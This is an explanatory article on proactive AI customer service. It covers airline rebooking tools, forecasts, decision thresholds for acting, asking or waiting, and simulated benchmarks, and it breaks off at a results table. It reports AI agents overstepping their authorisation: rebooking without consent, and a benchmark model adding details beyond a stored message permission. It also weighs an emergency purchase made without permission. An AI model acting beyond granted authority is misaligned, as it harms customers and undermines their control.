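# Reactive and proactive autonomous service, and the risks of acting on customers' behalf

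## From answering requests to acting first

Customer service is the help a business gives its customers, such as answering questions, correcting bills, paying refunds and changing bookings. Most of it is reactive, meaning that a customer notices a problem and contacts the firm, which then responds. Firms have always acted first in some cases, as when a bank employee calls a customer about an odd payment, but this took staff time, so they did it only when it seemed worthwhile.

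AI agents could make those exceptions routine. An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out steps in other software, such as looking up a booking, filling in a form or issuing a payment. Most recent ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A firm can have an agent watch its records for signs that a customer is about to have a problem, and deal with the problem before the customer knows about it. Customers can also use their own agents to deal with firms. In both cases, it matters who acted first and, separately, whether a person checked the action. Public discussion often conflates the two, as do some of the best-known forecasts.

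### What counts as proactive

In reactive service, a customer's request provides both the trigger and the goal. Preset automation acts when a rule set in advance triggers it, as when a standing order pays the rent on the first of the month. In proactive service, the system decides, without a request, that there is a need and when to meet it.

Preset automation can easily pass for proactive service, because the customer hears from the firm without having asked for anything that day. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a September survey of research on such systems, offer a test that separates the two. On their definition an action is a proactive intervention when four conditions hold:

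- The system introduces something that the customer's request, or the preset rule, did not already entail. This can be the need itself, the moment to act, a new sub-goal, a step to gather information, or a commitment to do something in the outside world.
- The system had a real alternative. In particular, it could have stayed silent.
- The system chose the action from its estimate of what the customer wants, what the situation is and what will follow.
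- The aim includes a benefit that the customer endorses, or a shared benefit in the task.

The conditions on novelty and silence distinguish most proactive service from reactive service and preset automation. For example, if a passenger asks for a later flight, a system that finds and books one is reactive, however much searching that takes. If the passenger ticked a box at purchase asking for the next available flight after any cancellation, the same booking is preset automation, since the passenger chose both the trigger and the action. If nobody requested or preset the change, and the system judged that the passenger needed a different flight and that it was time to book one, the booking is proactive.

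Some unrequested messages don't count as proactive. Tang and colleagues exclude notices required by law or company procedure, because the system doesn't decide whether to send them. Being proactive also doesn't depend on using memory. A warning about an immediate hazard may need no stored history, while an assistant that searches years of records when its owner tells it to is still reactive.

Tang and colleagues do not count choices of wording, search path or other details of carrying out a request as proactive, but the line is not always clear. A passenger who ticked the box for the next available flight, and gets one that leaves eleven hours later from another airport, could fairly object that the system decided more than a detail. The condition about benefit is even harder to apply to businesses, because an outsider can see that a message was unrequested but not what objective the firm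 gave the software. An unrequested text offering a paid upgrade to a passenger with a tight connection may be help, advertising or both.

### Initiative and autonomy

Initiative refers to whether the customer or the system takes the first step. Autonomy refers to how far the system carries out an action without a person's involvement. Tang and colleagues treat the two as independent. For example, software can give unrequested advice without making or changing a booking, and it can also complete an explicit request unsupervised.

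| | A person decides or carries out the action | The system carries out the action alone |
|---|---|---|
| The customer takes the first step | A customer asks for a refund and an employee pays it | A customer asks for a refund and an agent approves and pays it |
| The system takes the first step | An airline's system warns a passenger, unasked, that a connection looks tight, and the passenger decides what to do | An airline's system moves the passenger to another flight, unasked |

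The table reduces a scale to two columns. Human review, in which a customer or employee checks an action, can happen before or after the action takes effect. An agent that proposes a rebooking and waits for a supervisor's approval has taken the initiative but has little autonomy. If it instead rebooks at once and lists the case for staff to review in the morning, it has a lot of autonomy, but the review may come too late to help.

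Reactive and proactive service can fail in different ways, which is one reason to distinguish them. When a customer asks for a refund, an agent may pay the wrong amount, but the customer did want a refund. When the system acts first, it may also be wrong that there was a problem to fix. Human review reduces autonomy and may catch both mistakes, but it doesn't change who started the process, and an employee who approves hundreds of proposals a day may not look closely at any of them.

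### How far an action goes

A system can respond to a suspected need at roughly four levels. It can observe, reading data without showing the customer anything. It can notify the customer by sending information or a question. It can prepare an action, for instance by drafting a claim or finding a flight that the passenger can accept with one tap. Or it can execute an action, changing something in the outside world.

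Tang and colleagues use a slightly different set of modes: silent, ask, assist and act. "Assist" covers both information and drafts that the user can reject. Questions have a separate mode because answering them takes the customer some effort and the answer can change what the system does next. Tang and colleagues also recommend graded permissions, from reading and drafting, through reversible changes and external messages, to irreversible commitments, with each permission tied to an object, a purpose and a period of time.

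Authorisation here means permission that the customer gave for a stated kind of action, not permission that a system infers from behaviour. For example, a passenger who accepted three earlier rebookings without complaint has not authorised a fourth. Tang and colleagues put verified permissions in a separate record, which only an explicit grant, change or withdrawal of consent can alter.

A consequential action is one that spends money, makes a commitment, discloses data or changes a customer's rights or account. Most consequential actions happen at the execute level, but there are exceptions, and not everything at that level is consequential. Reordering the items in an app's menu is execution but hardly consequential. A text message about a medical appointment only notifies, but it discloses private information if it goes to a phone the whole family uses. Reversibility also matters, meaning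 how fully, at what cost and for how long the customer or firm can undo the action. A hold on a hotel room that lapses at noon is easier to undo than a non-refundable booking, even if the software took the same number of steps to make each.

### Whose agent it is

A firm's agent is an AI system that a business runs to serve its customers. It follows the firm's instructions, and it serves customers' interests as far as the firm's policies, its contracts and the law require, or as far as the firm finds worthwhile. A customer's agent is an AI system that a customer uses to deal with businesses. It follows the customer's instructions and is supposed to pursue the customer's interests, but another company usually builds and hosts it and has its own commercial interests.

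The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) suggests that customers' agents might navigate a website to cancel a membership or negotiate shipping rates for a business. The companies they deal with might not welcome either. Stoltz (2026), in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, reported in November that United Airlines had banned AI agents from booking flights on customers' behalf. CAPA's *AI*, an analysis of the airline industry, describes a fight over who owns the customer when an AI does the shopping.

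Customers seem to be moving faster than firms. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026 and found that they were about three times as likely to use an outside generative AI tool as the company's own chatbot to sort out a service problem. Use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots had not measurably changed since 2022. Among customers who used generative AI, 58% had used it to complete a task for them, as had 74% of the business customers among them. These figures are only weak evidence of demand for proactive service, because they cover tasks of any kind, and a person who tells an assistant to book an appointment is delegating a task but has still taken the first step.

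Whether an action counts as proactive also depends on which relationship one looks at. Suppose a customer's agent notices that a fare has dropped and, without asking, cancels the old ticket and buys a new one. This is highly proactive service to the customer, but the airline sees only an ordinary cancellation and sale.

### A flight cancelled overnight

Suppose an airline cancels an 8 a.m. flight at 1 a.m., while one of the passengers is asleep. The airline's agent has the booking and can find a few free seats on a 9.30 flight and plenty on another in mid-afternoon. Other passengers from the cancelled flight will want the early seats too. The agent has no information about why this passenger is travelling, whether the trip would still make sense a few hours later, or whether the passenger would prefer a refund.

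The agent could rebook the passenger on the 9.30 flight immediately. It could ask the passenger first and leave the booking unchanged until they reply. Or it could wait to see whether the passenger gets in touch or the situation changes. Rebooking secures a seat that may be gone by breakfast, but it may commit the passenger to a trip that no longer suits them. Asking leaves the decision with the passenger, who may not see the message for five hours. Waiting doesn't disturb the passenger, but it makes the other two options less useful. The agent could also combine options, such as by holding a seat for a few hours while it waits for an answer.

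Under the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Refunds and Other Consumer Protections* (2024), an airline that cancels a flight must automatically refund a passenger who is offered no alternative or rejects the one offered. The airline has seven business days to refund a credit card payment and 20 calendar days for other payments. The department's *Final Rule on Refunds and Other Consumer Protections II* (2024) restates a provision under which a passenger's failure to respond to an offered flight can count as a request for a refund. So a passenger who sleeps through a question about rebooking might, in some circumstances, get a refund but have no seat. Rebooking the passenger does not on its face remove the right to a refund, since the passenger can still reject the new flight.

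American Airlines already does something close to this with AURA (Automated ReAccommodation), a tool that predicts which passengers will miss a connection and moves them to another flight before they do. According to Elliott (2026) in *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?*, American says it launched the tool in 2023, but the well-publicised complaints came in August 2026. The newspaper columnist Marc Thiessen objected on X that the airline had changed his itinerary without asking. The media consultant Beverly Hallberg replied that the same had happened to her that day, and that she had spent part of a long wait on the tarmac phoning the airline to get her original booking back. Her case shows that a reversible action can still take the customer time and effort to undo.

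AURA's job is harder than the agent's in the overnight example. That agent knows the flight is cancelled and is unsure only about what the passenger wants, while AURA also has to guess whether the passenger will miss the connection. Elliott points out that planes make up time in the air and that connecting flights run late too, which is what happened to Thiessen and Hallberg. The passenger group Travelers United complains that the tool acts before passengers have landed or nearly landed, and that people now lose their connections even when they reach the gate in time. If so, this is over-proactivity, which means stepping in too early or doing more than the evidence or the customer's authorisation supports.

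American responds that the technology has cut the average delay to customers' final destinations by 25% since 2023. This is the company's own figure, and Elliott doesn't compare it with what would have happened without the tool. The average can also improve while a minority of passengers end up worse off. Still, even half of that reduction would be a large benefit if it came from AURA, and most of Elliott's readers favored the software. One suggested, as a compromise, giving the passenger a place on the later flight but keeping the original seat until boarding closes.

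### Products that act before a complaint

Most other announced systems go less far than AURA or keep employees involved. In December 2025 the Daily Tribune (2025), relaying a New York Post report, reported that American was using another tool, Connect Assist, to hold departing flights briefly for late connecting passengers. The software and airport staff together identify flights that connecting passengers might miss, and the software then checks whether the network can absorb a short delay. If the airline holds the flight, it automatically texts the passengers how long they have to reach the gate. The airline acts without being asked, but staff take part and the passengers keep the itinerary they bought. According to Elliott, the airline started with Dallas-Fort Worth and Charlotte and added Chicago, Miami, Philadelphia and Phoenix in 2026.

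Delta Concierge, the assistant in Delta's app, prepares options but leaves the choice to the traveller. According to PYMNTS's *Airlines Turn to AI to Manage Disruptions*, it predicts how weather or congestion will affect a flight and offers other flights or ground transport before the problem gets worse.

Other announcements are closer to statements of intent. In September 2026 Air Canada's head of customer experience, Tom Stevens, told an industry conference that the airline wants to understand what customers need before they have to ask, and to give its employees more information and more time (Falconer, 2026, *Air Canada targets more proactive, personalised passenger experience*). A month later, *Oracle thinks AI could fix your customer service problems* (Hale, 2026) covered the software company's pitch to businesses that their data could help them prevent complaints.

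On the customer's side, assistants have begun to complete purchases as well as suggest them. PwC's *How AI agents are changing who books travel and how* (2026) reports that agents are starting to book travel for consumers, and United's ban on them suggests the same. So many of the examples probably come from air travel because airlines learn of a disruption before their passengers do, the remedy is usually another seat, and seats run out.

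### Forecasts, and what each side hopes to gain

The most quoted figure about this shift comes from Gartner's March 2025 forecast that by 2029 AI agents would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human intervention, and that this would cut operating costs by 30%. In the announcement, Gartner gave neither the current share nor its method for arriving at the 80%. Gartner also sells advice to the managers who would have to prepare for such a change.

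The 80% forecast is about autonomy rather than proactive service, because an agent that resolves a customer's request alone is still answering a request. Gartner blurred this distinction by writing that agents would "proactively resolve service requests". It then mentioned finding and fixing problems unasked as a further possibility, but gave no number for it. Gartner's *Customer Service Leaders Should Strategically Integrate Agentic AI to Enhance Efficiency* (2025), an interview published the same day, predicts that customers' agents will start half of all service requests by 2030.

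Gartner's later forecasts are less optimistic. In September, Gartner (2025) predicted that no Fortune 500 company would have fully eliminated human customer service by 2028. This is compatible with the 80% forecast, which covers only common issues. In January, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each issue it resolves, more than many offshore human agents cost, and that full automation will be too expensive for most organisations. It also expects rules guaranteeing access to a person to raise the volume of human-assisted service by 30% by 2028. Gartner has not withdrawn the 80% figure in these announcements, but the promised 30% saving now looks doubtful on its own numbers.

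Surveys of firms suggest the same. *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 275 service leaders in July and August 2026, in which 4% said their organisations had achieved the return they expected from AI. *AI’s effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21% of 275 leaders had organisations that cut human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7%. Averaged over all the firms in the survey, ignoring differences in size, that is a reduction of about 3.5%. This is far below 80% of common issues, even allowing for firms that moved staff to other work instead of cutting jobs.

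Firms have reasons other than wages to carry on. The 321 service leaders Gartner (2026) surveyed in October 2025 put customer satisfaction, operational efficiency and successful self-service at the top of their priorities for 2026, and 91% reported pressure from executives to adopt AI. Proactive service appeals to firms mainly as a way to win business. Gartner forecast in January that a tenth of Fortune 500 firms would double their spending on customer service by 2030 to offer personalised, proactive help, hoping to increase loyalty and repeat purchases. An airline has a further motive, since moving a passenger off a connection they will miss frees a seat for someone else.

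Customers mostly hope for less effort. In *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human*, Davison (2026) reports that half of the 3,566 customers in Gartner's survey said interactions are easier when companies use generative AI, and that 87% called it essential to be able to reach a human. Those answers concern company AI in general, most of which only responds to questions. The comments under Elliott's article deal more directly with action taken without a request, though readers who choose to comment are not a representative sample. One passenger was glad that someone had looked out for him while he was in the air, since he might have lost the alternative seat if the airline had waited for his reply. Elliott objects that the passenger is the only party to the transaction with no part in the decision.

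## Decision theory: when to act, ask or wait

The airline's agent in the overnight example has to rebook, ask or wait without knowing what the passenger wants. Under decision theory, it would assign a value to each option's possible outcomes, weight each value by the outcome's probability, and choose the option with the highest total, called its expected utility. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, applied this method to software that offers help unasked. More recent models of proactive service extend his analysis.

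### Horvitz's thresholds

Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's Outlook email software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar or a new appointment. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment for the user to correct.

Take the choice between acting and doing nothing. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility of acting is p times the value of a wanted action plus (1 − p) times the value of an unwanted one. The expected utility of doing nothing has the same form. Plotted against p, each is a straight line, and acting becomes the better choice where the lines cross. If a wanted action gains the user B compared with doing nothing, and an unwanted one costs them C, they cross at

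p* = C / (B + C)

Software whose mistakes do as much harm as its successes do good should act once it is more than 50% sure. If its mistakes do nine times as much harm, it should wait until it is 90% sure. This threshold rises when the user is absorbed in another task, because an unwanted interruption is then more harmful, and falls when the user is in a hurry and would lose more by going without help.

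The software can also ask the user. A question usually bothers an uninterested user less than an unwanted action would, but it is usually a little worse than simply acting if the user does want the service. This gives two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the service. Doing nothing is best below the lower threshold, asking is best between the two, and acting is best above the higher one. LookOut's users could set the thresholds or the values assigned to outcomes, so the people who would suffer from its mistakes could decide how cautious it was. Horvitz also recommended that software do less when it is unsure. For example, if LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing.

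### A model for a stream of decisions

LookOut assessed one email at a time. The survey by Tang and colleagues models a system that monitors a customer's affairs continuously and can step in at any moment. The system can't directly observe most of what matters, so it keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. The state includes the progress of the task, the customer's goals, whether there is a need and how urgent it is, whether the customer is free to be interrupted, and outcomes the customer would endorse in the long run. The system updates the belief after every action and observation.

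Each action earns a score made up of its immediate and long-term benefits, minus the costs of interrupting, of asking, of mistakes and their repair, and of lost privacy. The system then compares the best thing it could do with doing nothing:

Δ = max Q(a) − Q(silence)

Here Q(a) is the total value the system expects if it takes action a now and makes the best choices afterwards, with later results counting somewhat less. "Max" means the highest Q(a) among the allowed actions other than silence. The system should step in only if Δ, the value added by stepping in, is above zero.

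Δ is not the same as the probability of a need. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, studied a "critic", a language model that interrupts another AI agent when it predicts that the agent will fail. Given one run that would fail and one that would succeed, the critic could tell which was which about 94% of the time. Yet its interruptions cut one agent's performance by 26 percentage points and hardly changed another's. An interruption can rescue a failing run, but it can also spoil one that would have succeeded. If nine in ten of the interrupted runs would have succeeded anyway, interrupting helps overall only if it rescues failing runs at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils successful ones. On a benchmark where agents failed often, the interruptions raised performance by 2.8 points.

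For a single decision about a need that either exists or doesn't, the model of Tang and colleagues reduces to something very like Horvitz's. The expected utility of each option i is then a straight line, uᵢ₀ + p·dᵢ, and the system should switch from option i to option j at

p = (uᵢ₀ − uⱼ₀) / (dⱼ − dᵢ)

In this formula:

- p is the probability that the need exists.
- uᵢ₀ and uⱼ₀ are the utilities of options i and j if there is no need.
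- dᵢ and dⱼ are the amounts by which those utilities rise if there is a need.

A crossing only matters if it falls between 0 and 1 and no third option does better at that point.

### The cancelled flight in numbers

Suppose that the need in the overnight example is for a seat on the 9.30 flight, and that the options have these invented payoffs to the passenger:

| | New flight wanted | New flight not wanted | Expected utility |
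|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | +70 | −10 | −10 + 80p |
| Rebook | +100 | −200 | −200 + 300p |

Asking a passenger who wants the flight is worth 70 rather than 100 because the seat may be gone before they reply. Asking a passenger who doesn't want it is worth −10 because it wakes them up unnecessarily. Booking it for that passenger is worth −200 because it commits them to a trip that no longer suits them and leaves them to sort it out.

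Asking becomes better than staying silent at p = 10/80 = 0.125, and rebooking becomes better than asking at p = 190/220, or about 0.86. So the agent should stay silent below 0.125, ask between 0.125 and 0.86, and rebook above 0.86. If the passenger's phone is off, asking is useless, and the agent should rebook from 0.67, where rebooking becomes better than staying silent.

Reversibility changes the answer a lot. If the passenger can easily cancel the new booking, so that an unwanted rebooking has a utility of only −20, the expected utility of rebooking becomes −20 + 120p and rebooking beats asking from p = 0.25. A wrong guess now does little damage, although the agent is no better at guessing what the passenger wants. The −20 has to include everything the passenger goes through to undo the change, including any time on the phone to the airline.

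The airline could also hold the seat while it asks. If this raises the value of asking a willing passenger from 70 to 95, rebooking without an answer is worthwhile only above p = 0.97, even at the original cost of 200. That calculation leaves out the other passengers from the cancelled flight, who can't take the seat while it is held.

### The firm's interest

These thresholds are right for the passenger, but the agent belongs to the airline. Suppose the airline gives full weight to the passenger's payoffs, but also counts the 60 it saves whenever it rebooks because it avoids a cash refund. Its value for rebooking becomes −140 + 300p, and the threshold above which it rebooks rather than asks falls from about 0.86 to 0.59.

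This can make the airline act too early even when its predictions are well calibrated. Suppose 100 passengers each have a 0.7 probability of wanting the flight, and exactly 70 of them do want it. Asking is worth 46 to the average passenger and rebooking is worth 10. With the extra 60, rebooking is worth 70 to the airline, so it moves all of them. For passengers with their phones off, the airline's threshold for rebooking falls from 0.67 to 0.47, and most passengers at the new threshold would not want the flight.

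The 0.59 figure assumes that asking never saves the airline the refund. This is probably too strong, since a passenger who says yes doesn't take a refund either. If a yes also saves the airline the 60, the threshold is about 0.81. The remaining gap between 0.81 and 0.86 comes entirely from passengers who don't want the new flight but never get their money back.

So the default for passengers who don't respond matters a great deal to airlines. Before the 2024 reforms, according to the Department of Transportation, some US airlines gave passengers a travel credit or voucher by default instead of their money. Now silence can count as a request for a refund. The trade group Airlines for America had urged the department not to treat a failure to respond as a choice not to fly, but the department replied in *Refunds and Other Consumer Protections (2024 FAA Reauthorization)* (August 2024) that the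 wording of the statute didn't allow that reading.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, examine the same conflict in other markets, where the seller both diagnoses the problem and sells the remedy, and customers worry about paying for treatment they don't need. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis and Subjective Evaluation* restates one of their results, that if diagnosis costs the expert nothing, equal markups on every treatment leave the expert indifferent between them and so free to report honestly, while unequal markups bias the expert towards one. Similarly, an airline that did equally well out of refunds and rebookings would have no financial reason to prefer either.

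A firm's interest can also make it act too late. If the airline could sell the 9.30 seat to someone else for an extra 60, it would subtract that amount from the value of rebooking and would never rebook without asking, however sure it was. But concern for repeat business should move any firm's thresholds closer to the passenger's, at least where passengers notice what happened and can choose another airline.

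Customers' agents can have the same problem. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a shopping agent whose platform has instructed it to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. The user gets an item that meets their request and sees nothing wrong, but loses part of the benefit of having an agent.

### The value of waiting

The example gave silence a value of 0, which assumes that an agent that does nothing at 1 a.m. can't act later. In the model of Tang and colleagues, Q(silence) includes the value of being able to keep watching and step in later. Suppose the agent will learn at 6 a.m., without asking, whether the passenger wants the flight, perhaps because the passenger always checks the airline's app at that time. If s is the probability that the seat is still free by then, waiting is worth 100 × p × s. If s is 0.5, the agent should wait rather than ask when p is below 0.33,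 instead of 0.125. If the seat is certain to still be free, the agent should wait at any p below 1. If it is certain to be taken, waiting is worth nothing and the original thresholds apply.

So scarcity is a better reason to act quickly than confidence is. This partly supports the airlines, since seats do run out after a cancellation, but they have no such reason to hurry when the later flights are half empty.

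Waiting can also help when the system has nothing more to learn, because the same action may be less disruptive later. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that notices at 9 p.m. that a researcher's project lacks some experiments and a summary. The researcher is busy and the main experiments need the computers, so the agent leaves the extra work until the researcher is asleep. On a smaller scale, Horvitz found that the longer an email was, the longer people preferred to spend reading it before LookOut offered to help, up to a limit.

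Needless help also leads people to stop paying attention. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, simulated a person making 100 decisions in alternating stretches of familiar and unfamiliar work. Without advice, the person was always right on familiar work and right 30% of the time on unfamiliar work. An AI could give advice, which was always correct. Each piece of redundant advice reduced the person's probability of following the next piece by 30%, while useful advice brought it back up. The person made 77% of decisions correctly with no advice, 85% with constant advice, and 91% under a policy that took account of their attention and withheld advice during familiar work.

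This result comes from a simulated person, and Steyvers and Mayer did not test the model's assumptions on real people. The advantage of silence also depends on how well people decide without advice. When the simulated person got only 80% of the familiar decisions right, the best policy was to advise all the time. Still, the simulation shows why a firm shouldn't judge each message on its own. A text about a trivial gate change may do almost no harm in itself but make a passenger less likely to read the one about the cancellation.

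### When a question is worth its cost

A question is worth asking if the answer might change what the agent does and the expected improvement is greater than the trouble of asking. The expected improvement is the expected value of the best decision after the answer, minus the value of the best decision now.

In the flight example with p = 0.7, the agent's best option without asking is to rebook, which yields an average of 10. If it could learn the truth instantly and without disturbing anyone, it would rebook only the passengers who wanted to go, for an average of 70. The information is worth the difference, 60. Delay and disturbance reduce that by 24, leaving a net value of 36. At p = 0.95 the information is worth only 10, because it would rarely change what the agent does, and this is less than the 29 lost by asking.

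The information is most valuable at p = 0.67, where rebooking and silence are equally good, rather than at p = 0.5, where the agent is most uncertain. An agent that chooses questions only to reduce its uncertainty can therefore ask the wrong ones. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a factory that blends sweets. Learning the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so a planner gains nothing by asking about it.

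Current AI agents are not good at telling these cases apart. Tang, Fan and colleagues built 43 planning tasks in which a person, or a simulated person, had facts that the agent lacked. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but didn't. Four leading language models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. When the models started without the hidden facts, 58–98% of their first plans were unworkable, compared with 5–28% when they started with all the facts.

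Agents do better if they calculate the value of a question before asking it. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), language models estimated how likely each possible user preference was, simulated the answers to a question, and asked it only if the expected gain exceeded a set penalty for asking. The tests covered guessing games, medical diagnosis, online shopping and predicting which flight a user would choose. Across different penalties, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The usual alternative is to ask until the model's confidence passes a fixed level, but the right level changes with the task and the penalty. However, in one test with a very high penalty, the method kept asking and did worse than an agent that never asked. It also relies on the models' own probability estimates, which were reasonably accurate for guessing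 animals but less so for diagnosing diseases.

Reversibility also affects when an agent should ask questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a user can easily correct a mistake, acting is itself a way to find out what the user wants. When simulated users could correct an answer afterwards, the paper's method asked fewer questions, while the methods it was compared with asked more. On household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask, while asking about a fifth as many questions. The paper also found that ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when set to think harder. The extra effort seems to have gone into composing a better answer rather than checking whether they had understood the request.

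Both methods were tested only with simulated users, who are probably more helpful than real ones. In the planning study, after an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of a standard simulated user's replies. The +70 for asking assumes that the agent can rely on the answer, but a passenger half awake at 1 a.m. may reply "ok" to a question they haven't read properly.

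### Authorisation and severe loss as hard limits

Everything so far involves trading costs against benefits. Tang and colleagues take two considerations out of this trade. An action is admissible only if the verified record of permissions covers it and if

Pr(L > H) ≤ ε

L is the severe loss the action might cause, H is the level at which a loss becomes unacceptable, and ε is the highest probability of a loss exceeding H that the designers will tolerate. The system looks for the best action only among those that pass both tests. When it doesn't know whether it has permission to act, it may ask but must not go ahead.

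The argument for a hard limit on permission is that a penalty can always be outweighed. If acting without permission merely costs 50 points, an agent will do it whenever it estimates the benefit at 51, and the agent makes the estimate. The airline's extra 60 would then be enough to buy its way past the passenger's consent. With a hard limit, high confidence doesn't turn into permission. An agent without authority to rebook has to choose between asking and silence even at p = 0.95, where rebooking would be worth 85 and asking 66. The limit costs the passenger 19 points in that case, which is the price of not having to trust the agent's arithmetic. (What counts as authorisation in law is a separate matter, for contracts and statutes.)

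The limit on severe loss is needed because an action can have an acceptable expected value and still risk a disastrous loss. A 1% chance of losing 5,000 has an expected cost of only 50, which a moderate benefit could outweigh, but a customer who can't afford to lose 5,000 may reasonably refuse the gamble. This limit is weaker than the one on permission, though, because the system estimates the probability of a severe loss itself. An overconfident system can underestimate that probability and take an action that meets the limit but still causes the loss.

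### An emergency with nobody to ask

Suppose an agent manages travel for a customer who is hiking on an island, out of phone range. A hurricane is approaching, the airport will close the next evening, and the last seats are selling. The hiker has allowed the agent to search for flights but not to buy them. A seat costs $900 and is non-refundable.

The case for buying the ticket is that an unnecessary one costs $900, while a missing one could leave the hiker in the path of a hurricane. Almost anyone would want the agent to buy it, and the hiker failed to authorise it only because they didn't think of it. If the agent does nothing because it lacks authorisation, it endangers the hiker by following a rule meant to protect them.

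The first argument against acting is that the agent doesn't know enough about the situation. The hiker may have left already or may be planning to shelter with friends, and the storm may change course. A standing exception for emergencies would also apply to every customer, and most customers are never in one. If one trip in 10,000 involves a real emergency and the agent's detector is right 99% of the time, only about 1 in 100 of its alarms will be real. Every passenger asleep at 1 a.m. would also meet the condition that "the customer cannot be reached". A firm that gains 60 from each rebooking would have a reason to classify many situations as emergencies, and would do so.

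The formal model doesn't settle the question. Staying silent never needs permission, but if L includes the harm from doing nothing, it fails the test on severe loss. Buying the ticket fails the test on permission. Asking doesn't help because nobody will answer. No admissible action is left, and the model doesn't rank the two limits. Tang and colleagues deal with this by setting aside escalations that a protocol requires, reasoning that the system then has no real option of staying silent. In effect, somebody has to write a rule in advance for what the system should do in an emergency.

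That seems the right answer for most purchases and contracts. The hiker could have approved emergency spending of up to $1,000, or named a relative for the agent to call, and a company selling such an agent should ask customers about this when they sign up. Without such a rule, the agent can still alert a person at the company, who can use judgement and take responsibility for it. The hard limit is least convincing when doing nothing could cost a life, no person is available and the action is cheap to undo. It would be hard to defend an agent that failed to buy a refundable ticket in that situation. Such cases justify a narrow exception with a spending cap and immediate human review, but they don't justify letting the agent infer consent whenever it is sure enough.

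### What theory cannot supply

The thresholds are only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate them, and the numbers in the flight example are all invented. If an unwanted rebooking costs the passenger 100 instead of 200, rebooking is better than asking once p reaches 0.75. If it costs 400, p must reach 0.93. The harm also varies between passengers. A commuter may hardly notice a change that ruins someone else's trip to a funeral, and the two bookings may look the same. Researchers can measure how often agents step in at the wrong time or do too much, but those measurements don't show how much each mistake harms each customer.

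Better records won't necessarily fill the gap because, as Tang and colleagues point out, a system can record the rejection of a poor suggestion, but when it stays silent it can't detect whether help was needed. If it learns from acceptances alone, it will come to favour moments when people easily say yes, and it may overlook people who would have benefited at other times. Acceptance is also ambiguous, since a passenger who boards the flight they were moved to may be grateful or may have decided that arguing wasn't worth it.

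Statistical methods can correct for some of this. If a firm logged how likely its system was to choose each action, it can reweight the results to estimate how a different policy would have done. This only works for actions that the old system sometimes took in similar situations. An airline that rebooks every passenger above 0.59 has no record of what would have happened if it had asked them, so reweighting can't estimate the results of asking.

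The direct solution is to randomize whether to step in when the right choice is unclear. Tang and colleagues recommend this where ethics review and safeguards allow it. Vasudev and colleagues propose a smaller version for AI critics, a pilot on 50 tasks before deployment. They report that the pilot correctly predicted whether interruptions would help or harm on the benchmarks they tried. An airline could run a similar experiment on nights with plenty of spare seats, when passengers who got only a question, or no help, could still fly in the morning. It would learn less about nights when seats are scarce, which is when acting first could help most.

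## Simulated tests of agents that offer help unasked

So far, researchers have mostly tested proactive agents on fictional people with fictional emails, calendars and bank balances, or on recordings of real people at work. These tests don't begin with a customer's request, so the agent has to decide whether there is anything to do. An airline could learn how much passengers value unrequested help by experimenting on real ones, but some of them would suffer from its mistakes.

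### How HALO works

The most detailed of these tests came out in October. Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, ran ten AI models through 400 scenarios set in the lives of 50 fictional people. Each person has email, a calendar, chat, contacts, a wallet, a database and some text files. There are eight scenarios per person, two for each of four types of need (the travel examples here are only illustrations):

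- A dependency is something missing that a future activity requires, such as a valid passport for next month's trip.
- A blockage is an activity that has started and can't continue, as when a cancelled connection leaves a traveller stuck halfway.
- A risk is a possible loss that hasn't happened yet, such as a missed connection.
- An opportunity is an optional benefit, such as a free upgrade. Nothing goes wrong if the person misses it.

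Each scenario consists of four to six events, such as an incoming email or a new calendar entry, none of which is a request for the agent's help. To test an agent at a given point, the researchers reset the person's apps, replay the events up to that point, and let the agent look things up without limit. The agent then takes one action or none. At least one important fact it needs is not in the events, only in the database or a file. Every scenario also has a point when help would be too early and a later point when it would be too late.

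In one family scenario, events had made it useful to send a message for the user. A stored authorisation allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both found the restriction before acting. Qwen sent the two words, and a human judge accepted this. Claude added a name, a location and a request about Saturday morning, and the same judge rejected its message as excessive. Claude's message was probably easier to understand, but it disclosed details that the user hadn't agreed to share.

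Reminders can fail in the opposite way. In a household scenario, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave an adequate reminder, passing on an instruction not to pry at a panel and explaining how to have someone sent out. The reminder from OpenAI's small GPT-OSS-20B was insufficient because it suggested freeing the panel and gave no usable contact.

Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses, 800 from each model. They sorted the responses into four levels, which match the observe, notify, prepare and execute levels described earlier, and decided whether each response was acceptable. When they rejected one, they recorded whether the agent had wrongly stayed silent, stepped in too early or too late, or done too little or too much.

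### What the annotators rejected

Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.88% of its responses acceptable. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was DeepSeek V4-Pro with 56.63%. The table shows results for six of the ten models, as percentages of each model's responses.

| Model | Stayed silent | Executed something | Wrongly silent | Too early | Too much | Acceptable |
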